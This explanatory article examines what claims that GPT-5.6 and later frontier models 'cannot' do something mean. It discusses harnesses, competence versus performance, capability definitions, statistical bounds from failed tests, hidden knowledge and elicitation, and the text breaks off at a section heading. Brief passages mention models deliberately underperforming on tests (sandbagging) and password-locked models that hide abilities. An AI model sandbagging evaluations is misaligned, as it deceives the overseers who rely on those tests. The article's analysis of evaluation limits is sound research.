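# Whether GPT-5.6 and Later Frontier Models Can Be Said to Lack Any Capability

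## What does it mean to say that a model cannot do something?

An inability claim is a statement that an AI model lacks some capability, such as "GPT-5.6 cannot break into a well-defended computer network on its own." GPT-5.6 is a family of large language models (programs that have learned from huge amounts of text how to answer or continue a piece of writing) that the American company OpenAI released in July 2026. Developers make inability claims when they argue that a model is safe to release, and critics make them when they argue that the technology has limits. An inability claim goes further than a report that a model failed a test, because it also covers attempts that nobody has made.

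The sentence about the network could mean at least six things. Taken strictly, it means that GPT-5.6 would fail however many times an attacker tried. Most speakers mean something weaker, for instance that it would get in only once in a thousand tries, or only after running up a computing bill that no attacker would pay. Others mean that the model declines the request or that a filter blocks it, neither of which shows whether it has the skill. The sentence may also mean that the model lacks a tool for sending commands to other machines, without which it can only write about a break-in. Quite often, "cannot" means only that nobody has seen the model do it, because nobody has run the test.

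Testers who allow a single attempt can easily miss the difference between a model that never succeeds at a task and one that seldom does. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes a model's reasoning, counts a task as out of the model's reach if the probability of success is below a threshold close to zero, and as reliably solvable if it is above a second, higher threshold. Results on tasks in between vary from one attempt to the next. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) reports a case from the Chinese company Baidu. A partly trained model solved 0.05 per cent of the problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, with one attempt at each, and 6.67 per cent with 128 attempts at each. It solved none of the 2026 problems, even with 128 attempts. The claim that the model could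 not solve AIME problems was therefore false for the 2025 contest but true for the 2026 contest within 128 attempts. After further training on examples matched to its weak points, the model solved 26.67 per cent of the problems in each contest with the same number of attempts.

### GPT-5.6 and the models released since

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes three models. Sol is the flagship, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. Each has an adjustable "reasoning effort", which is how much it thinks before answering. The developer page, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists six settings (none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max). Medium is the default, so someone who reports that Sol failed a hard problem through the developer interface, without changing the setting, has tested it three steps below its maximum. The system card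 reports OpenAI's own test results as a curve of scores across effort levels instead of a single number.

The developer page also settles some inability claims without any test. Sol accepts text and images but returns only text. It accepts at most 922,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of input and produces at most 128,000. "Sol cannot speak" is true in the sense that it has no audio output. "Sol cannot produce a picture" is true of the model itself, but the page lists image generation among the tools that a developer can attach to it. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards) for Sol, so outsiders who find a gap in its skills cannot check whether a little more training would close it.

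Several newer frontier models, meaning the most capable general models of their date, had appeared by December 2026. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, at the same time as Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Meta released Muse Wonder on October 12, according to The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the November releases: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between the 10th and the 18th, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on the 16th, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the 17th. (GPT-6.2 Sol is a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol.) Which of these models is strongest depends on the settings. Zvi Mowshowitz notes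 in his newsletter, thezvi, that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's widely used index of test scores when it runs at max effort, but ties with GPT-6.2 Astra when it runs one setting lower.

### The model and the system around it

People always use a model as part of a system that also includes the prompt, the tools, and a harness, which is the software that feeds the model its inputs, keeps its memory and runs its tools. A claim that a model cannot do something can therefore be true in one harness and false in another.

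*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives a clear example. On SWE-sweep, a software engineering benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), Neon scores 12.8 per cent in a simple harness called mini-SWE and 39.0 per cent in Antigravity, Google's own environment for programming agents. Google is promoting Antigravity, so the second number calls for some caution. But ARC Prize found the same pattern on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. As thezvi quotes the results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard harness, at a cost of $24,200, and 100 per cent in a harness adapted to the provider, at a cost of $4,100. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol went from 54.9 to 98.2 per cent with the same change, so it did better in the adapted harness than Astra did in the standard one.

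Conversely, a system may be unable to do something that its underlying model can do. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Fable blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, but Mythos, which Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations, does not. When Fable blocks a request, an earlier model called Opus answers instead. A tester who overlooked this could record a weak answer from Opus as Fable's.

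In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions of a test: the software that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking the next token from the scores, content filters, hidden instructions and tools. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and suggest counting a feature as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in all their tests of that model. When the software around a model becomes very elaborate, they would rather speak of a new model.

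The rule is sensible, but it can give different answers to different people. Customers cannot remove OpenAI's filters, so the filters are present in every test they run. OpenAI can remove them, and its card reports tests for disallowed content on GPT-5.6 without the system-level safeguards. Two honest testers could therefore disagree about what "GPT-5.6" can do because one counts the filters as part of it and the other does not.

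### Competence and performance

Even when everyone agrees on the boundary, a failure may have little to do with the skill under test. In 1965, Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics the distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying capacity, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion, perhaps while tired or distracted. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of a person who can read but has something blocking their eyes. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines and asked when a strange error reveals a deep difference from human minds and when it is only superficial.

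Researchers tend to say more readily that a language model passed a test without having the skill than that it failed a test while having it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, consider this habit a bias. To avoid talk of what a model "knows", they define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They then describe obstacles that can keep a competent model from performing well.

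A model may fail a test because the task demands an extra skill. Hu and Frank, whose experiment Millière and Rathkopf discuss, tested whether models distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied." Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. The question required the model to state a judgment about grammar, which is a separate skill from distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

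Another obstacle is too little computation. An experimental model that refines its internal state over repeated steps had to fill in the blank in a short passage. Someone had put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the (blank) were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few steps, but settled on the correct answer, "glow sticks", when given more.

Mechanisms inside the model can also interfere with each other. One small network had already learned a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that method. It kept failing on new sums until later training removed the memorised answers.

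The Baidu team met a similar case in ordinary engineering work. After a further round of training, their model's score on BBH, a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14. Li and colleagues traced this apparent loss of reasoning ability to the training run, which had left out the signal that teaches a model where to stop. The outputs showed that the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing. When they restored the signal without changing the training data, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before that round of training.

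If a defender may call any failed part of a task "auxiliary", no failure will ever count against a model. This problem arises in a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that performance dropped when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the skill in question. An experimenter can check the first condition by removing the need to count and seeing whether performance improves.

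That answer is good enough for science, but it is less useful to someone who needs the shuffled puzzles solved. If GPT-5.6 fails at a job because of an incidental demand that always comes with it, then for that person the model cannot do the job, however competent it is under ideal conditions. It can be true both that the model has the competence and that it cannot do the job, provided that each speaker specifies which claim they are making.

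### Success "if it tried"

Harding and Sharadin turn this thought into a definition. A model has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They adapt the idea from a long philosophical debate about human abilities, in which one standard proposal is that a person can swim if she would swim were she to try. On this definition, a model that answers a sum with a poem has not shown that it is unable to add, because it may not have tried to add. A single failure does not refute a claim of ability either, because the definition concerns general abilities. A batter who can hit home runs may well miss the next pitch.

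To test such a claim, an evaluator has to choose a set of queries and a condition for success on each. Harding and Sharadin's example is Kevin, who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict matches what the testers already know. If they hand him vases from the Yuan dynasty instead, his mistakes are evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Many disputed claims about AI models rest on sound tests whose queries poorly matched the ability named in the headline.

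The difficult word in this condition is "trying", which Harding and Sharadin keep in quotation marks because they treat language models as non-agents. For a system without a will, "trying" to add can mean that the prompt, examples and settings have directed its processing towards addition and away from chatting or refusing. But evaluators still need some sign of trying other than success, or they can explain away every failure by saying that the model was not really trying. Written reasoning that works on the problem is one such sign, and partial progress is another.

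A second philosophical objection goes back to Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm. Suppose a woman is so terrified of spiders that she could never bring herself to touch one. If she tried to pick one up, she would succeed, since nothing is wrong with her hands. The definition therefore counts her as able to do it, but many people think she is not. Philosophers still dispute whether any analysis in terms of trying can avoid such examples. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that there is no consensus about the human case, but they think they can do without one.

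For AI models the objection has a practical side. A model that refuses every request to write malicious code resembles the woman with the spider. Someone who worries about misuse should side with the definition and count the model as able, since a clever prompt or more training might remove the refusal. An ordinary user, who will never see it try, has reason to say that it cannot. (Deliberate underperformance on tests, or sandbagging, raises the same problem in a harder form.)

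### A definition over a whole task family

Harding and Sharadin's word "reliably" leaves open how often a model must succeed, and on which queries. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) fills this gap with a mathematical definition. A task consists of a probability distribution over items, which are single questions or situations, and a judge, which is a rule that turns the model's output into a result such as pass or fail. Running a model f on a task t many times gives a distribution of results, P(t). A capability is any function C(f) that depends only on the distributions P(t) for the tasks in a family T, which may be infinite.

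With addition, for example, each pair of whole numbers is a separate task, and the judge returns 1 for a wrong sum and 0 for a right one. The average result on a pair is the model's error rate on that pair, which Wu and colleagues call the risk. They count the complete list of these risks as one capability, and the worst-case risk, which is the highest error rate on any pair, as another.

Suppose that one model has a 1 per cent chance of getting any given pair of numbers wrong, and that a second model is perfect on a million pairs except for one, which it always gets wrong. The second model is far better on average, but its worst-case risk is 1, compared with 0.01 for the first. Under the definition, which model "cannot add" depends on how we choose to summarise the errors. The definition is useful because it makes that choice explicit, whereas in everyday talk about capability people make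 it without saying so. Wu and colleagues also prove limits on what a finite number of tests can certify about such summaries.

This definition makes no reference to "trying" and treats the model as a closed box that the evaluator may question but not retrain. A better prompt changes the items, and fine-tuning produces a different f. Instead of arguing about trying, evaluators can therefore state which prompts and which version of the model the claim covers. However, somebody must also specify the family. This takes one line for addition, but nobody has managed it for "legal reasoning" or "scientific judgement", and Wu and colleagues simply assume that the evaluator knows the whole family in advance.

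### Four blanks to fill

A claim that a model cannot do something can be checked only if it states a task family, the conditions, a success rate and a date. Specifying the conditions takes the most work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Harding and Sharadin, recommends that evaluators report the system's name and version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, how they accessed it, its settings and tools, and its budget of tokens or queries. One claim of this form, based on Google's figures, is that in November 2026 Gemini 4 Neon in the mini-SWE harness could not solve a fifth of the tasks in SWE-sweep. The claim is false if Antigravity replaces mini-SWE.

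OpenAI makes a weightier claim in its July card, that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in cybersecurity testing. The task family is narrow and fairly clear. It leaves out attacks in which a skilled person does part of the work, although OpenAI grants in the same passage that the models can find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits. Harding and Sharadin point out more generally that people may be able to do something with a model that the model cannot do alone. In the quoted sentence, OpenAI describes the conditions only as "cybersecurity testing". "Unable" suggests a success rate of zero, but zero successes in ten attempts is much weaker evidence of inability than zero in ten thousand.

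The date mattered most, because at the start of September OpenAI announced, as Rediff reported, that GPT-6 Astra could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, given suitable tools and access, without step-by-step human direction. The July sentence may still be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, but if shortened to "AI cannot attack hardened targets on its own", it would have been out of date after about eight weeks.

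## Why does a failed test prove less than a passed one?

If GPT-5.6 breaks into a test network once, the tester knows it can do so, at least under the conditions of the test. If it fails, the cause may be a lack of skill, but it may also be an unclear prompt, too little reasoning effort or a faulty test, and the tester often can't tell which from the output.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a similar problem with software in 1972, when he wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen wrote similarly of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." (Sampling means drawing answers from a model, usually with some randomness.) When critics published a failure of GPT-3, Branwen wanted to know whether any prompt would have worked, which can't be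 determined from one bad prompt.

Both remarks rest on the difference between "some" and "all". One example proves that a bug exists, or that a model can solve a problem. To prove that no bug exists, or that no prompt would work, a tester must try every case. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's sentence, points out that this is possible when the cases are few. For example, a tester could ask a model that runs without randomness for all 81 products from one times one to nine times nine, and would then know exactly which ones it gets right with that prompt. Hardly any disputed claims about AI concern a set of tasks that small.

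### Lower bounds without upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2024), argues that safety tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a success proves that the model can do at least that much. They cannot set an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the model's best performance. The paper's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 per cent of one class of software flaws in a benchmark. After researchers built better software around the model, it exploited 71 per cent of them in a single attempt and all of them in several.

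Testing partial skills separately can underestimate a model, because models can learn from material in their prompts while they work. Suppose a tester measures each component of a cyberattack separately and finds the model just short of the required level on all of them. The model might still acquire what it lacks during a real attack, so the tester cannot conclude that it is unable to carry out the whole attack.

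How much a failed test proves depends on who else might draw out the ability. If the worry is misuse, testers only have to find what human attackers could find. They may have an advantage, since a developer can let them fine-tune the model or test a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, such testers' failure would be good evidence that attackers would fail too, but they thought it extremely unlikely that the evaluations of 2024 met this standard. Testers lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and a hostile state might have better experts. If the worry is a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, testers would have to be as good at using its abilities as the model itself.

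The lower bound set by a passed test may also not hold for other tasks. A model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but it may do better or worse on real attacks, which do not come from that set.

### How much twenty failures rule out

Even with a perfect prompt and a sound test, some doubt remains for purely statistical reasons. Suppose that a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a run would be only 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

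p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n straight failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the true success rate is close to 3/n for large n. For n = 20, the bound is 13.9 per cent. If the true success rate were any higher, a tester would see 20 straight failures less than one time in twenty.

A success rate of 13.9 per cent is plenty for someone who can keep trying. Researchers use the term pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

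pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 13.9 per cent, a user who makes 50 attempts has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Twenty failures are therefore compatible both with a model that never succeeds and with one that almost any persistent user could get to succeed. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of failures.

| Failures, with no success | Highest plausible success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
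|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 13.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% |

Putting one formula into the other gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(k/n) on the user's chance of a success, which depends only on the ratio of the user's attempts to the tester's. If the two make equally many, the user's chance could still be as high as 95 per cent. To bring that limit below 5 per cent for a user with 50 attempts, the tester needs more than 2,900 failures and no successes. The Baidu model that solved none of the 2026 AIME problems in 128 attempts each could still have had a success rate of up to 2.3 per cent on any one of them.

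Published pass@k scores usually omit this margin. Researchers typically draw n answers to a question, mark them, and calculate what share of the possible groups of k answers contains at least one correct answer. If all n answers are wrong, the score is zero, even though the true probability of a correct answer may be higher.

The calculation assumes that every attempt uses the same prompt, model and settings, and that the attempts are independent. Testers can easily break the independence assumption without noticing. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero the model gives practically the same answer every time, so twenty failures on the same prompt are no more evidence than one. In the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, one participant pointed out that a bad prompt at temperature zero will keep producing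 the same wrong answer, even when generating varied answers and ranking them would almost always yield the right one. The participant added that some widely shared examples of GPT-3's errors had come about this way.

Users break the first assumption when they rewrite the prompt after each failure. Their fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first, so the bound from the tester's single prompt does not apply to it.

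Pooling different tasks also misleads testers, because an average over single attempts does not show which failed tasks a model would solve with more attempts. Suppose one model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each task in a set, while another always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 10 per cent with one attempt per task. With 50 attempts per task, the first scores 99.5 per cent and the second still scores 10 per cent.

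### Facts that a model encodes but does not produce

Even a thousand attempts with one prompt can miss something the model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden knowledge in three small models with public weights (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They asked the models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and gave them no search tool. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark every answer as right or wrong.

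They then needed a measure of knowledge that did not depend on which answer the model happened to give. They paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often a scoring method put the right one higher. The external methods used only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, such as the probability of writing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method was a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers inside the network as the model processes an answer. The researchers trained the probe on questions about different people, books and companies from those in the test, so that it could not learn the test answers during training.

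One question was "Which company produces the Volvo B58?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent, and it never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer scored higher in three of these pairs when scored by the probability of writing it, in five when scored by the probability of "True", and in all eight when scored by the probe.

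On average, the probe's score was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external method, with differences of 14 per cent for Llama, 48 for Mistral and 57 for Gemma. These are relative differences between ranking scores, so they do not measure how much of their stored knowledge the models fail to express. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Yet for 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once.

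By the formula for zero successes, the chance of getting such an answer with that prompt is below 0.3 per cent per attempt. A tester could fairly say that the model does not give the answer when asked that way, but it would probably be false to say that the model lacks the information. Still, recognising a right answer in a list is easier than producing it, and a reader may hesitate to call something knowledge if only a classifier attached to the network can extract it.

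The same experiment shows that a high pass@k may be of little use to someone who cannot check the answers. The models' most likely answers were right for 21.2 per cent of the questions. A judge who could always spot a correct answer among the 1,000 would have reached 44.3 per cent, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Using the probe to choose an answer gave only 23.7 per cent.

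All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far smaller than GPT-5.6. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment on the larger Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, and found a gap of 12.5 per cent. That is close to Llama's figure, so it does not settle whether greater size closes the gap.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3, using only their behaviour because their internals were not accessible. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the model was shown the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model could supply it more than half the time, and as known only if the model also answered each of four questions about it more than half the time. Two of those questions ask for the fact in reverse. A model may be able to say,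 for example, where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning before they answered, the frontier models could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them. With reasoning, the models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The definitions do not explain the pattern of errors as easily. Models did badly on reverse questions, but when given a list of answers, they picked the right one as often as they did for direct questions. This suggests that they had encoded the fact but could not recall it from the reverse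 question alone.

Reasoning also helps on questions that need no working out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, mostly on questions that ask for a single fact. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, using up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models tested, and in some cases nearly doubled it, so the models gave correct answers that they almost never gave when resampled without reasoning. One control replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On one set of questions, accuracy still rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent. The repeated sentence contained no information, so some of the failures without reasoning must have come from too little computation before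 the answer.

These experiments all concern factual recall, and none covers GPT-5.6 or a later model. But they show that a tester can make many attempts and still have tried only one way of asking.

### What a finite number of tests can certify

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, whose definition of a capability appeared in the previous section, asked when a finite set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Their answer depends on whether the claim is about an average or about every case.

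The easy case is estimating a model's average error rate. If a tester can draw tasks at random from a known distribution, the error rate in the sample approaches the true average as the sample grows, however the model works internally. By a standard inequality, about 4,600 tasks are enough to estimate the average to within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

Models usually have to work in several settings, such as different hospitals or countries. Wu and colleagues prove that if these settings share no tasks, the tester can do little better than test each one separately, and the amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the number of settings. If the settings do share tasks, the tester can draw one pool of tasks for all of them and reuse the results. A task that is twice as common in one hospital as in the pool counts double in the estimate for that hospital. To keep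 a few heavily weighted tasks from distorting the result, the tester splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages.

The number of tests this needs is at most proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

Here m is the number of settings, ε is the error the tester will tolerate, and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. V measures how uneven the weights must be in the worst setting, even with the best possible pool. If each setting uses a different half of a shared question bank, every weight is either zero or two, and V is at most 1. Because m enters only through its logarithm, going from ten such settings to a thousand increases the testing needed by far less than a hundredfold. The method does not help with the questions people will ask a model next year, since nobody knows their distribution.

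Claims about every case are much harder to support. Wu and colleagues model the system under test as a small logical circuit that takes a string of n bits, giving 2^n possible inputs, and ask how many it gets wrong. They prove that no testing method limited to T queries can reliably estimate the number of errors to within M for every such circuit if T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of 2^n.

The proof compares a perfect system with one that makes 2M + 1 errors, all in one unbroken block at a random place in the list of inputs. The tester's T queries have at most a one in four chance of hitting the block. Otherwise, the tester sees only correct answers from either system and has to give the same estimate for both. The true error counts are 0 and 2M + 1, so no estimate is within M of both. If a coin toss decides which system the tester gets, the estimate will be off by more than M at least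 three eighths of the time. Knowing that the circuit is small does not help, since a rule such as "give a wrong answer between these two numbers" takes very little circuitry.

A model could be asked to add about 1.1 trillion different pairs of numbers below 2^20, which is roughly a million. If it got 2,001 neighbouring pairs wrong, its average error rate would be about two in a billion, and a tester who tried 137 million pairs would have only about a one in four chance of finding any of the errors.

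A limited number of tests cannot prove that a model always succeeds at a task, just as it cannot prove that the model always fails. The claim that a model can add any two numbers covers every case, and no feasible number of correct sums establishes it. Likewise, almost any tester would struggle to distinguish a model that always fails from one that succeeds only in a small hidden block of cases. A failed test therefore proves less than a passed one when the claim is that a model can do something at least once. If the claim is that it always can, a single failure disproves it and a pass proves little.

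Testers can avoid this difficulty if they know something about how a model's errors are distributed across inputs. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that a system computes some parity function, 20 random tests have a more than 99.999 per cent chance of revealing whether it is the wrong one. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for large language models. The proof itself is about circuits, although Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks. It also covers only testers who cannot look inside the system.

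### When a pass shows little and repeated failure shows a lot

People deciding whether to release or rely on a model usually need to estimate how likely it is to have an ability, which doesn't require proof. A failed test can change that estimate more than a passed one.

Suppose a model with the relevant skill gets a four-option question right 90 per cent of the time, a model without the skill guesses and gets it right 25 per cent of the time, and a tester starts out thinking the model is as likely to have the skill as to lack it. By Bayes' rule, which weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the result, a right answer raises the probability that the model has the skill from 50 to 78 per cent. A wrong answer lowers it to 12 per cent, which is a larger change. If the question and its answer have leaked into the training data, a model without the skill might get it right 85 per cent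 of the time, and a right answer would then raise the probability only to 51 per cent.

A pass is nearly conclusive when the model could not have guessed or memorized the answer, as with a working attack on a previously unknown flaw. Even then, it shows only that the model can succeed, which may be enough for a safety team but not for a customer who wants the same result every day.

How much a failure proves depends on how often the test would miss a real ability. Suppose again that the tester starts with a 50 per cent probability that the model has the ability. A single casual attempt might miss a real ability 80 per cent of the time, so a failure lowers the probability only to 44 per cent. Now suppose that five expert teams try, with different prompts, tools and training methods, and that each would miss a real ability 30 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, the probability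 that all five would miss it is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 per cent. After five failures, the probability that the model has the ability is also about 0.24 per cent, so together the failures are strong evidence of inability by any ordinary standard.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the teams' failures are independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all five teams share a blind spot, perhaps because they use the same harness or because the model deliberately underperforms on tests. After five failures, the probability that the model has the capability is still about 9 per cent, and adding more teams with the same blind spot cannot bring it much lower. A sixth team using entirely different methods would provide more evidence than another fifty like the first five.

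The result also depends on how likely the tester thought success was before the test. If the model's predecessor almost managed the task, a tester might reasonably start with a 90 per cent probability that the new model can do it. The same five failures, with the same risk of a shared blind spot, would then lower that probability to 48 per cent, or roughly even odds.

Barnett and Thiergart write that a failure to draw out an ability is not strong evidence of its absence "on its own", and these figures support this. Their broader claim that tests cannot set upper bounds is right if an upper bound has to be certain. A bound that holds with a stated probability is possible, but only if someone can estimate how often good testers miss real abilities. Researchers could measure that rate by hiding a known skill in a model and seeing how often testers find it. The estimate would be least trustworthy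 for abilities that no human has. Fine-tuning is one of the strongest ways to draw out a skill, but as Barnett and Thiergart observe, it needs examples to train on, and nobody can supply examples of a kind of attack that no one has discovered.

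## How much do prompts, tools, computing budget and further training change the result?

Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed on a test and how it would have performed with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows what the best possible elicitation would achieve. But a tester can change one condition without changing the model and see how much the score changes. In one set of tests from September 2026, it changed by more than 60 percentage points.

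### Prompts

The standard example of a prompt changing the result comes from BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH, the benchmark on which the Baidu team's model lost and regained its score. Suzgun and colleagues assembled it in 2022 from 23 tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. One task, Web of Lies, gives a series of statements about who tells the truth. For example, Anna lies, Ben says that Anna tells the truth, and Carla says that Ben lies. The model must say whether Carla tells the truth, and the correct answer is yes. Models that had to answer at once got about half of these yes-or-no questions right, roughly what guessing would achieve. When the prompt included worked examples that went through the statements one at a time, the models copied the method and got nearly every question right.

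Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A model that must answer at once has to work out every step before it produces its first word. If it writes "Ben lies" along the way, it can read that back and has only the next step to work out. A critic who tried the direct prompt in 2022 and concluded that the models could not follow a chain of claims about who is lying would have been wrong, since a different prompt showed that they could, without any retraining.

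Developers have since trained their models to reason in steps without being told to, so worked examples now matter less, and how much a model reasons depends less on the prompt and more on the reasoning-effort setting. Irrelevant details in a prompt can still lower a score. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as evidence that a model can have an ability and not show it when prompted.

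### Reasoning effort

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six reasoning effort settings to measure how much the setting affects the score. Each task is a small turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether the model completes the levels and how many actions it needs compared with people who played the same games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter.

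| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

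In the Standard harness, going from medium to max raised the score by 24 points and almost halved the cost. This is probably because a model that thinks harder works out the rules of a game sooner and then needs fewer moves, each of which costs money. Similarly, ARC Prize observed in the replays that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

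The effort setting made little difference in the Provider Adapter, where the best and worst scores are 3.2 points apart, compared with 45.2 in the Standard harness. So the effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness, even for one model on one benchmark.

Oddly, the table shows that Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. This may be partly chance, since ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. Its testing policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and all twelve runs in the table cost more than that. A tester who kept to the limit would have had to stop every run early and might have reported much lower scores.

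### What the two harnesses kept between moves

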